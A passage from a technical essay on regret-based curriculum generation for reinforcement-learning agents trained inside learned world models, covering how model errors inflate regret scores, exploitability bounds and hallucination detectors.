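A small bias like this would do little harm if the agent trained on random levels, but selecting levels by regret increases the share of faulty ones. Suppose a generator scores 1,000 levels. On 980 of them the model is accurate, and regret lies between 0 and 0.3 because the agent is already fairly good. On the other 20, a model error produces an in-model regret of 0.8, although the real regret is 0. Random sampling would pick one of these faulty levels 2% of the time, but if the generator keeps only the 20 highest-scoring levels, all of them will be faulty.

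Keeping more levels dilutes the faulty ones. If there are 20 faulty levels, they make up only 20% of a top-100 list. But the search finds more faulty levels as it goes on, so they can eventually fill a list of fixed length. If only one level in 10,000 is faulty, 200,000 draws will turn up about 20, enough to fill a 20-level list as long as they outscore everything else. A longer search therefore finds more of the model's errors, instead of the better levels it would find in an exact simulator.

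Many methods choose levels by the rank of their score and ignore its size. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single level with an abnormally high score could otherwise dominate the sampling. Ranking limits the effect of one such level, but it doesn't help much when there are 20. If the chance of replaying a level is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, and all 1,000 levels stay on the list, the 20 faulty levels at the top still take up 48% of replays.

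The example deliberately uses errors that are rare, large and clearly separate from everything else. In a milder version, 1,000 levels have the same real regret, and each level's score has a small random error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the top level's score is about 0.32 too high on average. The top 20 scores are about 0.24 too high on average. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the value of the prize. Searching ten times as many levels raises the top level's average overestimate only to 0.39, so the overestimate grows slowly with the number of levels searched.

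Real levels also differ in real regret, and then part of a high score is genuine. If real regret has standard deviation s, the errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow independent bell curves, the share of a level's above-average score that comes from error is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose a level's regret score is its real regret plus an independent model error, with standard deviations s and σ across levels. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.3, error accounts for a tenth of the score's variance, and selection works nearly as well as it would in an exact simulator. Error's share rises to half at s = 0.1 and 92% at s = 0.03. The share can grow during training even if the model never changes, because real regret clusters near zero as the agent improves, while a frozen model's errors need not shrink.

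Scoring each level several times removes only part of the error. Averaging four runs halves the random error, but if the model leaves out a wall in every run, the error from the missing wall remains in the average.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed in hand-written simulators, using exact regret, that a selector can end up choosing almost only one odd class of levels. The experiment mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones whose goal was in either the left or the right arm, with no clue for the agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for missing it. An agent can only guess in a T-maze, so it averages 0, while the best policy for each T-maze gets 1. Its regret therefore stays at 1, above the ordinary mazes' maximum of 0.9. A version of Prioritized Level Replay that selected levels by exact regret ended up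 training almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on the ordinary ones.

A hallucination can have the same structure. If a level includes the model's random draw that decides which door hides a phantom coin, the best policy for that level goes straight to the coin, but the agent has to guess. Beukman and colleagues designed their environments to expose the problem, and they say it has not been a major one in earlier benchmarks, partly because practical scores measure regret poorly. They expect the problem to grow as the measures improve.

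### Which errors raise which scores

No practical method computes regret exactly, so the scores that approximate it have to be examined one by one. The values below are for four made-up levels, of which only the first shows a real weakness in the agent. A success is worth 0.9 and a failure 0, except on the last level, where the ordinary route is worth 0.6 and a false shortcut 0.95. The agent's value estimates are accurate, rewards are not discounted, and each outcome is decided at the final step.

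| Level | Gap to a reference policy | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fails half its runs through its own mistakes | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The level is impossible, but the model grants success at random in half the runs | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The level is impossible, but the model grants success in 1% of runs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| The agent always succeeds by the ordinary route and never tries the false shortcut | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

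Three of the four scores are identical for the real weakness and the coin flip. Only the comparison with a reference policy separates them, because the reference policy is subject to the same luck as the agent. However, that comparison is also the only score that is misleading for the shortcut. The other scores would be misleading for the coin-flip and 1% levels even in an accurate simulator of a game of chance, because no policy can control the randomness. World models that sample their predictions add this kind of randomness to games that had none.

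**The gap to a trained reference policy** is sensitive to model errors that a policy can learn to exploit. In PAIRED, the antagonist and the generator receive the same reward, so both gain when the generator builds a level with an error in the model's physics and the antagonist exploits it. The score stays high until the protagonist learns to do the same, which can take a long time. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained two driving agents with the same algorithm on the same tracks. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy. The simulator was exact and the difference in skill was real, but the result shows that a gap between two similar agents may not close by itself.

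The original PAIRED estimate uses the antagonist's best episode, which will usually be a success on the coin-flip level, so the score there rises from 0 to 0.45. Anyone using PAIRED in a world model should compare the antagonist's average return with the protagonist's average return.

A weak antagonist finds fewer tricks. Mead and colleagues observed this in mazes with a locked door, where PAIRED rarely produced levels that required the key because the antagonist had never learned to use one. FARR, by contrast, trains a fresh policy to solve each level it scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a direct but computationally intensive approximation of regret. The extra training makes the estimate more accurate in an exact simulator, but in a world model it also acts as a dedicated search for false shortcuts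 on every level. On levels where the model is wrong, a better estimate of in-model regret is therefore further from real regret.

**Positive value loss** rises when outcomes are better than the agent expected. A phantom coin raises the prediction error through the reward $r_t$, and a jump to a place from which the agent usually wins raises it through the value of the next state, $V(s_{t+1})$. The calculation is the same whether or not the coin exists. But if the phantom coin appears every time, the agent learns to expect it and the prediction error disappears. Over a long training run, this score is therefore higher for irregular hallucinations, whereas the gap to a reference policy is higher for reliable ones.

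For each step, the standard formula adds up the errors from that step to the end of the episode, then sets the total to zero if it is negative. The errors from a coin that appears and promptly vanishes therefore roughly cancel out. The formula in *Imagined Autocurricula* sets negative errors to zero before adding them up, so only the coin's appearance counts. If the errors over a 22-step episode are pure noise, the second formula gives a score more than three times as high, but the two agree when every error is positive.

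**Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) can give an unsolvable level a high score after one lucky run. In a deterministic simulator, the highest return so far proves that the level allows at least that much, but in a world model it proves only that the model once produced that return. On the level where the model grants success in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300. After the first success, the score is 0.89, close to its maximum, even though nobody can solve the level. Discarding the recorded return after a while would be a simple precaution.

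**Learnability**, p(1 − p) for success rate p, ignores errors that happen always or almost never, and it can't exceed 0.25, so a wildly wrong reward has no more effect than a slightly wrong one. It peaks when the model's errors decide about half the runs. Rutherford and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, or how inconsistent the agent's performance is. In a world model, part of the inconsistency belongs to the model. If q is the agent's success rate for one particular random draw of the model, the score splits into

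$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where the average and the variance run over the model's draws. On the coin-flip level, q is always 0 or 1, so the first term vanishes and the whole 0.25 comes from the model. A designer can estimate the first term by fixing the model's random seed, running the agent several times, and repeating this with other seeds. Some of the variance across seeds is legitimate, for instance when the model invents an easy landscape in one draw and a hard one in another. Treating each seed as a level of its own takes care of that.

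How often the agent trains on coin-flip levels depends on how strictly a method selects levels, as well as on its scoring formula. With its default settings, Rutherford and colleagues' method tests 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and fills half of each training batch from those and the other half with random levels. If 2% of the random levels were coin flips, all 100 of them would be among the 1,000 kept. They would then make up about 6% of the agent's training levels, compared with 2% under random sampling and 100% in the worked example.

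*Maximised negative advantage*, a newer score from Mead and colleagues, measures how much a good position got worse. It takes the highest value reached over the next few steps, counting rewards along the way, and subtracts what the agent had at the end of those steps. If an agent's estimated value rises to 0.7 as it nears a key and falls to 0.2 as it wanders off, the drop of 0.5 is a sign that a better policy was available. This reasoning assumes a deterministic environment. In a world model, the value may have fallen because a model error made the key disappear. Objects that disappear therefore raise this score, much as objects that appear raise positive value loss. Mead and colleagues also filter out levels the agent has never solved. A single false success in the model is enough to get an impossible level past this filter, and a wall that the model adds by mistake can keep a good level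 out permanently.

Cho and colleagues split regret into an error in the value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. The gap in future value depends on how well a learned predictor matches the true dynamics, so they train a small network to predict the next state and add its average error to positive value loss. In their exact simulators, a large error marks a situation the network has yet to learn. In a world model, the "true" next state is itself a network's output, so the added term would be largest where that output is erratic and would push the generator towards the levels a designer most wants to avoid.

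Weighting prediction error too heavily hurt performance even where the simulator was exact. Cho and colleagues' agents solved 70% of test mazes at the default weight of 1 and 60% without the prediction-error term, a difference within the spread between runs. At a weight of 100, they solved 7%.

### How well the scores track regret without model errors

These scores are harder to correct for model error because they don't track regret closely even in an exact simulator, as Rutherford and colleagues found in earlier tests. They also tested an idealized method that scored levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and drew only from levels known to be solvable. Failure rate corresponds closely to regret on those levels, and this was the only method that matched learnability on both of their single-robot tests. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because it picked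 impossible ones.

A world model can't supply that restriction, because checking solvability inside the model only shows whether a level can be solved under the model's dynamics. On the levels at issue here, that check passes some unsolvable levels and rejects some solvable ones.

In 2026, Mead and colleagues compared the newer and older scores by how well the resulting agents did on hand-designed test levels. They did not measure how well the scores correlate with true regret. All the methods below choose among random levels, and the figures are average success rates over eight runs. In Sokoban, the agent must push boxes onto marked squares.

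| Training levels chosen by | Plain maze | Maze with key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Positive value loss (PLR) | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| MaxMC (PLR) | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Maximised negative advantage (PLR) | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |

No score is reliable across the three games, so a good result in one gives a designer little assurance about the next. Positive value loss did about as well as chance in the plain maze and far worse in the maze with a key and a door, where only a small subset of levels require the key. When the same team used ACCEL, which edits earlier levels, MaxMC beat maximised negative advantage in Sokoban by 51% to 21%, although maximised negative advantage had done better in the key maze.

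When Mead and colleagues trained a generator to maximise positive value loss or MaxMC directly, the resulting agents were at best as good as those trained on random levels, and usually worse. Their simulator was exact, so the generator could exploit only the flaws of the score. The result is more worrying for a generator in a world model, which could exploit the model's flaws as well.

### Conditions for the argument

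The case for expecting many false levels rests on assumptions that may fail in a given system. One is that the generator can reach the model's errors. If it only picks well-covered start states and runs them for a few steps, there may be hardly any faulty levels to select, and the worked example would start from 0.02% instead of 2%. Editing existing levels, as ACCEL does, can have the opposite effect by turning one faulty level into many. ACCEL relies on neighbouring levels having similar regret, which probably holds for false regret too. For example, if a start state near a certain ledge triggers an error, many slight variations of it will too.

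To raise regret, the errors must also raise the best achievable return by more than they raise the agent's return, or lower the agent's return by more than they lower the best achievable one. The ten-route calculation gives a reason to expect some upward bias, but that bias may not dominate. In a game with one reward at the end, a rollout that degenerates into noise probably never reaches the reward under any policy. Such errors lower regret, so the generator misses good levels.

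For example, in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, described earlier, the controller trained at the lowest temperature survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the learned game, so its in-model regret was at most 14. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, while another of their controllers averaged 1,092, so its real regret was at least 899. A regret-seeking generator would therefore have scored the level as almost solved and moved on to others, even though the controller did badly in the real game. In-model regret may still have been high for most of that controller's training, because it stays high until the agent learns to exploit the model's error.

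Finally, the search has to find the errors. Learned generators often search poorly. Mediratta and colleagues note that a PAIRED generator must set more than 169 parameters of a maze before it receives any reward, and that it often collapses onto a narrow range of designs. Such a generator could miss rare errors, or it could happen to collapse onto a faulty design and stay there. Simple random search with a ranked list, as in Prioritized Level Replay, finds errors at the rate they occur and keeps them, though a better search would find more.

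Measuring the share of false levels among those selected would show how these assumptions play out in practice. *Imagined Autocurricula*, the most direct experiment on regret-style selection inside a world model, does not report this share. Mead, Cho, Beukman, Rutherford and their colleagues all ran their comparisons in exact simulators, where it is zero by definition. The 2% in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and the share in a real system could be much higher or lower. A small study could estimate it. Someone with a trained world model of a Procgen game could take 100 levels from the generator's list and 100 at random, replay both sets in the real game, and count how many in each have high regret only in the model.

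## What the agent learns from levels built on model errors

No one appears to have tracked an agent as it trained on levels built on model errors and picked by a regret-seeking generator. The evidence on what such levels teach is indirect, and comes from robot policies trained in world models without a level generator and from environment design in exact simulators. What the agent learns depends largely on whether the model makes the same mistake every time.

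### Errors that repeat

Suppose the false shortcut from the previous section, which scores 0.95 against 0.6 for the ordinary route, leads through a wall that the model always lets the agent pass. In the real maze, an agent that tries the shortcut pushes against the wall until time runs out and scores 0.

| | Agent's return in the model | In-model regret | Agent's real return | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
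| Before it learns the shortcut | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After it learns the shortcut | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Inside the model, this looks like successful training on a hard level. The generator drops the level because the agent has no regret left on it in the model, and moves on to the next error. The generator measures regret only in the model, so it doesn't return to the level when the agent develops a new weakness in the real maze.

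Replay can also reinforce accidental behavior. With a score such as positive value loss, the agent first has to pass through the wall by chance. The generator then replays the level more often, which gives the agent more chances to learn the shortcut. Under random selection, the agent might not have seen that level again.

Even when the world model is frozen, the generator can keep finding new errors, because the agent keeps changing and each change exposes it to new parts of the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe the same drift in robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. In one of their examples, the model shows a successful grasp while the real gripper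 misses the object. *HaWMPO* (2026) traces unstable training of such policies to wrong frames, which produce wrong rewards that the policy then adapts to.

In practice, the agent can fail to improve. *WoVR* includes results for an earlier method, WMPO, which uses its world model as a plain substitute for the environment. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks, WMPO raised success on one group of tasks from 36.4% to 65.4%, but success on the group with the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. *WoVR*'s own method reached 35.8% on that group. It changes the model, the start states and the training data together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from exploited errors.

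*PlayWorld* (2026) provides a clearer case. It fine-tuned robot policies inside two video models. One model had learned from 30 hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised, including many slips and missed grasps. The other had learned from human demonstrations, which mostly succeed, and its most common mistake was to show failed attempts succeeding. Fine-tuning in the play-trained model improved real success rates by up to 65%. In the demonstration-trained model, the policy began to exploit the false successes, training became unstable, and real success fell. People had chosen the tasks in both cases. A regret-seeking generator would probably make the second case worse, because it would favor start states where the model wrongly allows success and the agent therefore seems to have room to improve.

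### Errors that vary

By contrast, the model puts the phantom coin from the previous section behind a different door from one draw to the next. Training can't improve the agent's guess, so if each draw counts as a level, regret never falls and the level stays on the list. The main harm is lost training time, since the agent could have spent those episodes practising something else.

Beukman and colleagues call the result *regret stagnation*. In their T-maze experiment, described earlier, a selector settled on levels of this kind. Stagnation happens because the minimax regret objective depends only on the worst regret. Two policies with the same worst regret count as equally good, even if one is useless on every other level. Once the agent has lowered its worst regret as far as possible, the generator keeps selecting the levels where it occurs, and the agent stops improving on the others.

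In another of their experiments, the agent had to pick the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and on others it had to guess, with stakes ten times as high. Prioritized Level Replay with exact regret trained its agents almost entirely on the guessing levels, and they failed even when the correct lever was visible. The effect also appeared in simulated robots, where some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot couldn't know. A four-legged robot trained this way scored -50 on ordinary walking, compared with 257 for the alternative described below. The damage isn't always so severe. When the generator could blindfold the agent in a maze, it did so on nearly every level, but the agent still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

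The alternative is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), which works in rounds:

1. Train the agent and generator as usual, ideally until neither can improve.
2. Keep the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise on the levels chosen so far.
3. Start a new generator that may choose only levels the agent can distinguish from the earlier ones, and train only on the parts of episodes where the difference has become visible.
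4. Repeat until the generators have covered all levels, or in practice for a few rounds.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the agent's regret on the levels chosen earlier and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi agents always chose correctly when they could see the answer, and they guessed no worse than the other agents when they could not.

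In a world model, ReMiDi should help with the phantom coin, because the later rounds would move on from the guessing levels. It could do harm with the wall, because if the agent learns to walk through it in the first round, step 2 prevents all later rounds from correcting that behaviour.

There is also a practical obstacle, because ReMiDi requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their environments, but they acknowledge that doing so may be impractical elsewhere. A diffusion model rarely generates precisely the same frame twice, so a literal comparison would treat every level as new, and the guessing levels would return in each round. A designer would need a looser test of whether two levels look alike to the agent.

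### What remains of the regret guarantee

Low regret in the model still says something about reality, provided that the model's errors in predicting returns are small. With V and $\hat V$ as before, suppose the model's value error is at most e, both for the agent π and for the policy $\pi^*$ that is truly best on the level. Then

$$V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*) + e \le \hat V(\hat\pi^*) + e, \qquad V(\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi) - e$$

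The middle step uses the fact that no policy does better in the model than $\hat\pi^*$, the model's own best policy. Subtracting the agent's return from the best return gives

$$R(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + 2e$$

Real regret is therefore at most in-model regret plus 2e. If training has reduced in-model regret to 0.05 and e is 0.2, real regret could be as high as 0.45. If both conditions hold on every level, the bound also holds for worst-case regret.

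The bound is much weaker than the theorem of Dennis and colleagues, which guarantees success on every solvable maze. For a maze whose best return is 0.9, a bound of 0.45 still permits the agent to fail half the time. If every success is worth at least 0.5 and a failure 0, the bound rules out only an agent that fails every attempt, and once e exceeds 0.225, it no longer rules out that agent either.

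The bound holds even if the model is inaccurate for $\hat\pi^*$. Before the agent learns to walk through the wall, the error inflates in-model regret, which makes the bound loose but still valid. Afterwards the agent follows the false route, and the model overestimates the agent's return by 0.95. Training can therefore raise e, and an estimate from an early version of the agent may be far too low for the final one. A developer can measure the agent's part of e by running the agent in the real environment. The other part is harder to measure because nobody knows the best policy for the real environment.

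Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, prove a related bound that starts from errors in single predictions. They measure these by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two have no outcome in common. For a policy that is optimal in the model, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step,

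$$\text{real regret} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{true}} + \epsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{true}}$ is the average prediction error along the paths that the truly best policy takes in the model, and $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the same average for the model's best policy. Errors that neither policy encounters don't count. With γ = 0.9 and both averages at 0.01, real regret is at most 3.6, when the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the same errors give a bound of 396 on a scale that ends at 100, which is no information at all.

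The bound also assumes that the model's internal state captures everything relevant in the agent's observations. Both bounds, like the regret identity, apply only to levels that also exist in reality.

### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

Regret compares two policies, so what matters is whether the model ranks them in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a definition on this. A model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

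$$V(\pi) > V(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat V(\pi') > \hat V(\pi)$$

In the wall example, the ordinary route is worth 0.6 both in reality and in the model, but the wall is worth 0 in reality and 0.95 in the model, so the model reverses their ranking. This reversal causes the level's false regret before training and, after training, the real regret that the generator can't detect. Whenever regret is zero in the model but not in reality, the model must rate the agent's policy at least as high as the truly best policy. The phantom coin is a different kind of error, because if no coin exists in reality and both doors are worthless, there is no true ranking to reverse.

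The paper's main theorem is that reversals are unavoidable on any set of policies that contains some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The exceptions are when the model ranks all policies in the same order as reality, and when all policies get equal returns in the model or all get equal returns in reality.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. A model that never reverses the order of two policies must therefore correctly identify which small changes are improvements. The returns are smooth enough functions of the action probabilities that a model that does this throughout even a small region must rank all policies correctly.

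The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. But the theorem proves only that a reversal exists. The two policies might differ negligibly, or training might never come near them.

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both differences exceed it. It then derives a *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds that no such reversal exists. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, and δ as the model's largest total variation distance from reality over all states and actions, the safe horizon is

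$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

At a tolerance of 1, equal to the highest reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$:

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon at tolerance 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | about 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 |

A discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The model's error would then have to be at most about one in ten thousand on every prediction.

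The proof also supplies a value for e. For an effective horizon h, the model's value error for any policy is at most

$$e = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, e is 1, so real regret is at most 2 higher than in-model regret, out of a possible 11. With h = 100 and the same δ, the bound 2e is 99.5 out of a possible 100.

These figures are worst cases and usually too pessimistic. In two three-state examples with γ = 0.9, the formula's upper limits on the size of a reversal were 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. A two-state example in the paper reaches the limit exactly, so no formula that uses only δ and the horizon can give a tighter one.

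A designer can't easily apply the formula to a video model either. The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and δ is the error on the worst prediction. If the model lets the agent through one solid wall every time, δ is 1, however good its other predictions are. Total variation also counts all wrong outcomes equally, so when the real game and the model are both deterministic, a sky in slightly the wrong colour gives δ = 1, just as a missing wall does. The formula is more useful for showing how much the error must shrink as the horizon grows. At tolerance 1, doubling the horizon requires at least a fourfold cut in the worst error.

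Within the safe horizon, the guarantee means that if the reference policy used to estimate regret beats the agent by more than ε in the model, it can't lose to the agent by more than ε in reality. It might still be no better than the agent, in which case the level is false. The theory also covers one environment at a time, so a designer who relies on the safe horizon needs a δ that holds for every level the generator can produce.

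### False levels as random variation

False levels might do little harm if they work like the random variation that developers often add to simulators. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment gives this some support. Their model couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room, yet the controller trained at temperature 1.15 did well in the real game. The right way to dodge a fireball is the same whatever the number of monsters, so the error hardly affected what the controller needed to learn. The transfer results of *Imagined Autocurricula* also show that selecting levels by score can help overall, even if some of the selected levels were false.

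False levels should also be harmless if the agent can recognise them. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) show that a curriculum can change the mix of levels an agent sees without changing the best policy, provided that the agent can identify the level from what it has observed so far and that training still includes every level that occurs in reality. By the same reasoning, an agent could learn one response to an impossible scene and another to a real one. In practice a single neural network produces both responses, so habits learned in impossible scenes may still carry over to real ones.

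The reply fails when a false level and a real one look alike but require different actions. Suppose the wall looks the same in all of the model's draws but is open in some and solid in others. The shortcut through the wall is worth 0.95 when it is open and 0 when it is solid, while the ordinary route is always worth 0.6. The agent gains from trying the wall only if it is open in more than 63% of the training episodes (0.6/0.95). If the model leaves it open in 2% of random draws, an agent trained on random levels will keep to the ordinary route and do well in the real maze.

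A regret-seeking generator breaks this safeguard because it controls the percentage. While the agent takes the ordinary route, only the levels with an open wall have any regret (0.35), so the generator selects those. Once the agent switches to the shortcut, the levels with a solid wall have a regret of 0.6, and the generator switches back. This switching can continue indefinitely. If the two reach equilibrium, the agent's minimax-regret policy is a compromise between the real maze and one that can't exist. The agent tries the wall 37% of the time and has a regret of 0.22 on both kinds of level, which no further training can reduce. In the real maze it earns 0.38, compared with 0.6 for the agent trained on random levels.

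Jiang, Dennis and colleagues observed this kind of chase in an exact simulator. Their agent crossed up to eight rooms and then ate either an apple or a banana, without knowing which was correct on that level. The apple was correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana was correct the other 30%, for a reward of 10. The banana was the better choice, with an average reward of 3 against 2.1 for the apple. Prioritized Level Replay kept changing how often each fruit was correct, and its agents did worse than those trained on random levels. When the team fixed the odds at their true values and used the method to choose only the room layouts, the agents learned to cross more complicated layouts and their returns improved.

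Holding the odds fixed is a drawback if the agent needs practice with rare conditions. In a driving game with invisible black ice, the same team let the generator choose icy tracks freely but corrected what the agent learned from them. Their method, SAMPLR, replaces each reward and next state with ones drawn according to the true odds of ice, given what the agent has seen so far. On test tracks with ice on 40% of the surface, SAMPLR agents scored 195, compared with 95 for agents trained on random levels and 43 for those trained with Prioritized Level Replay. With realistic amounts of ice, the scores were 616, 581 and 543, respectively.

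SAMPLR needs the true odds and a simulator that can produce the corrected outcomes. In the wall example, the true odds of an opening are zero, and the corrected outcome is a collision that the world model sometimes fails to predict. A designer who had both would already know which levels are false.

The harm also depends on whether the agent can recover from a wrong guess. An agent with memory could try the wall, notice that it is solid and take the ordinary route, losing a few steps. If the model's error is a nonexistent bridge over a pit, the agent falls on its first attempt in the real environment and cannot try another route.

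## Recognising levels that could not exist

To keep false levels out of training, a designer has to recognise them before the agent plays them. A world model can be wrong about the layout, the effect of an action or the reward, and no single check catches all of these errors. Some levels also look suspicious even though they could exist.

### Three kinds of false level and two look-alikes

Suppose the real game places walls at random, always includes exactly one goal, and gives a reward when the agent steps onto it. The generator's list might contain these five levels:

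| Level in the model | What is wrong | Could it happen in the real game? |
|---|---|---|
| The maze has two goals, and only the farther one gives a reward | The layout | No |
| The maze is legal, but the agent can walk through one of its walls | The dynamics | The maze could, the walk could not |
| The maze is legal and every move is correct, but a dead end gives the reward | The reward | The maze and the moves could, the reward could not |
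| Walls enclose the goal on all sides | Nothing, but nobody can solve it | Yes |
| A single corridor winds inwards in a long spiral, and the recordings contain no spirals | Nothing, but the model has no data on it | Yes |

An impossible layout can be harmless. If the model generates a maze one column wider than the real game allows, an agent that gets lost there would probably get lost in a real maze too. The two-goal maze is a false level because its regret depends on the impossible part. The agent runs to the nearer goal and earns nothing, a mistake it can't make in a game with one goal.

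If the world model's dynamics are wrong, each frame may show a legal position even though the step from one frame to the next is impossible. A check therefore has to compare consecutive frames and take the action into account. If only the reward is wrong, this comparison does not reveal the error, because every frame is correct. The same applies when an episode ends too early or too late.

A level with an enclosed goal is useless, but it could exist. If one appears on the list, the regret estimate may be wrong and the world model may be working properly.

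The spiral may be the most valuable level of the five, since a designer uses a generator to find situations that the recordings lack. The model may or may not predict it correctly. But many detectors respond to unfamiliarity, so they tend to flag the spiral along with the walk through the wall.

### How a large world model hallucinates

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied where such errors arise and whether signals inside the model can predict them. They collected 65,600 episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games, with the true action and reward at every step. They trained on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10. Because they had a working simulator for every task, they could collect more data wherever the model did badly.

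Their world model has 350 million parameters and largely follows Dreamer 4. An encoder turns frames into latent states, and a decoder turns predicted latent states back into images. The model makes each prediction from noise in a few steps, much as a diffusion model does, and estimates the finished latent state at every step.

Hansen and Wang found three ways in which this model hallucinates.

In *perceptual hallucination*, the encoder and decoder change the scene before the model predicts anything. Given a maze it had never seen, the model put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a different maze from its training data. The borrowed walls may form a legal maze with the new goal, so that the agent gets a fair level, but not the one the level generator selected. They may also enclose or cover the goal. A designer who later tests the original maze in the real game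 would be using a level the agent never trained on.

In *action marginalisation*, the model produces a plausible video that hardly depends on what the agent does. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) suggests that this can happen because, in recorded play, recent motion often reveals the next action and the likely actions lead to similar next frames. A model can therefore predict well while making little use of its action input.

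In *scene divergence*, a rollout drifts into something physically impossible. Hansen and Wang's example is a ball in the video game Pong that jumps back into play after a point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* documents similar errors in five other models, including balls and paddles that vanish and balls that reverse direction mid-flight.

In the maze examples, perceptual hallucination concerns the layout, and the other two concern the dynamics. None of the three covers the reward, which the model also predicts.

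### Three detectors and how well they work

Hansen and Wang devised a detector for each of the three failure modes. The detectors use quantities the model already provides, so they need no labels or extra training.

The *round-trip residual* takes the predicted latent state $\hat z$, decodes it into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

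The round trip tends not to reproduce a garbled scene or a half-formed object accurately. *Flow instability*, $u_f$, measures how much the estimate of the finished latent state changes during the second half of the steps from noise to prediction. If the past and the action determine what comes next, the estimate should settle early. *Inter-seed variance*, $u_s$, measures how much predictions from the same past and action differ across several random starting points.

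All three readings also rise when a lot is moving on the screen. To correct for this, Hansen and Wang divide each one by m, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next.

The detectors were tested on about 9,000 recorded 24-frame sequences that the model had not trained on. Rollout quality was measured by how much closer a rollout came to the real frames than a video that repeats the last known frame. Each detector's reading had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this measure, so higher readings went with worse rollouts.

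That is a strong result for signals that take so little compute, but it is less useful to someone designing a level generator. The sequences came from 200 tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks. A designer usually works with one game and needs to tell its good mazes from its bad ones.

A second test has the same limitation, because it measured how well detectors identify tasks the model handles badly. Its metric was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

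| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than a frozen frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene (m) alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

In the last column, motion alone does about as well as the detectors. This is probably because repeating a frame is hard to beat when little moves, so scenes with little motion easily count as failures. Dividing by a small m also raises the detectors' readings in these scenes. Some of the agreement between the detectors and the measured quality may therefore come from motion rather than the model's errors. The detectors outperform motion more clearly at spotting ignored actions.

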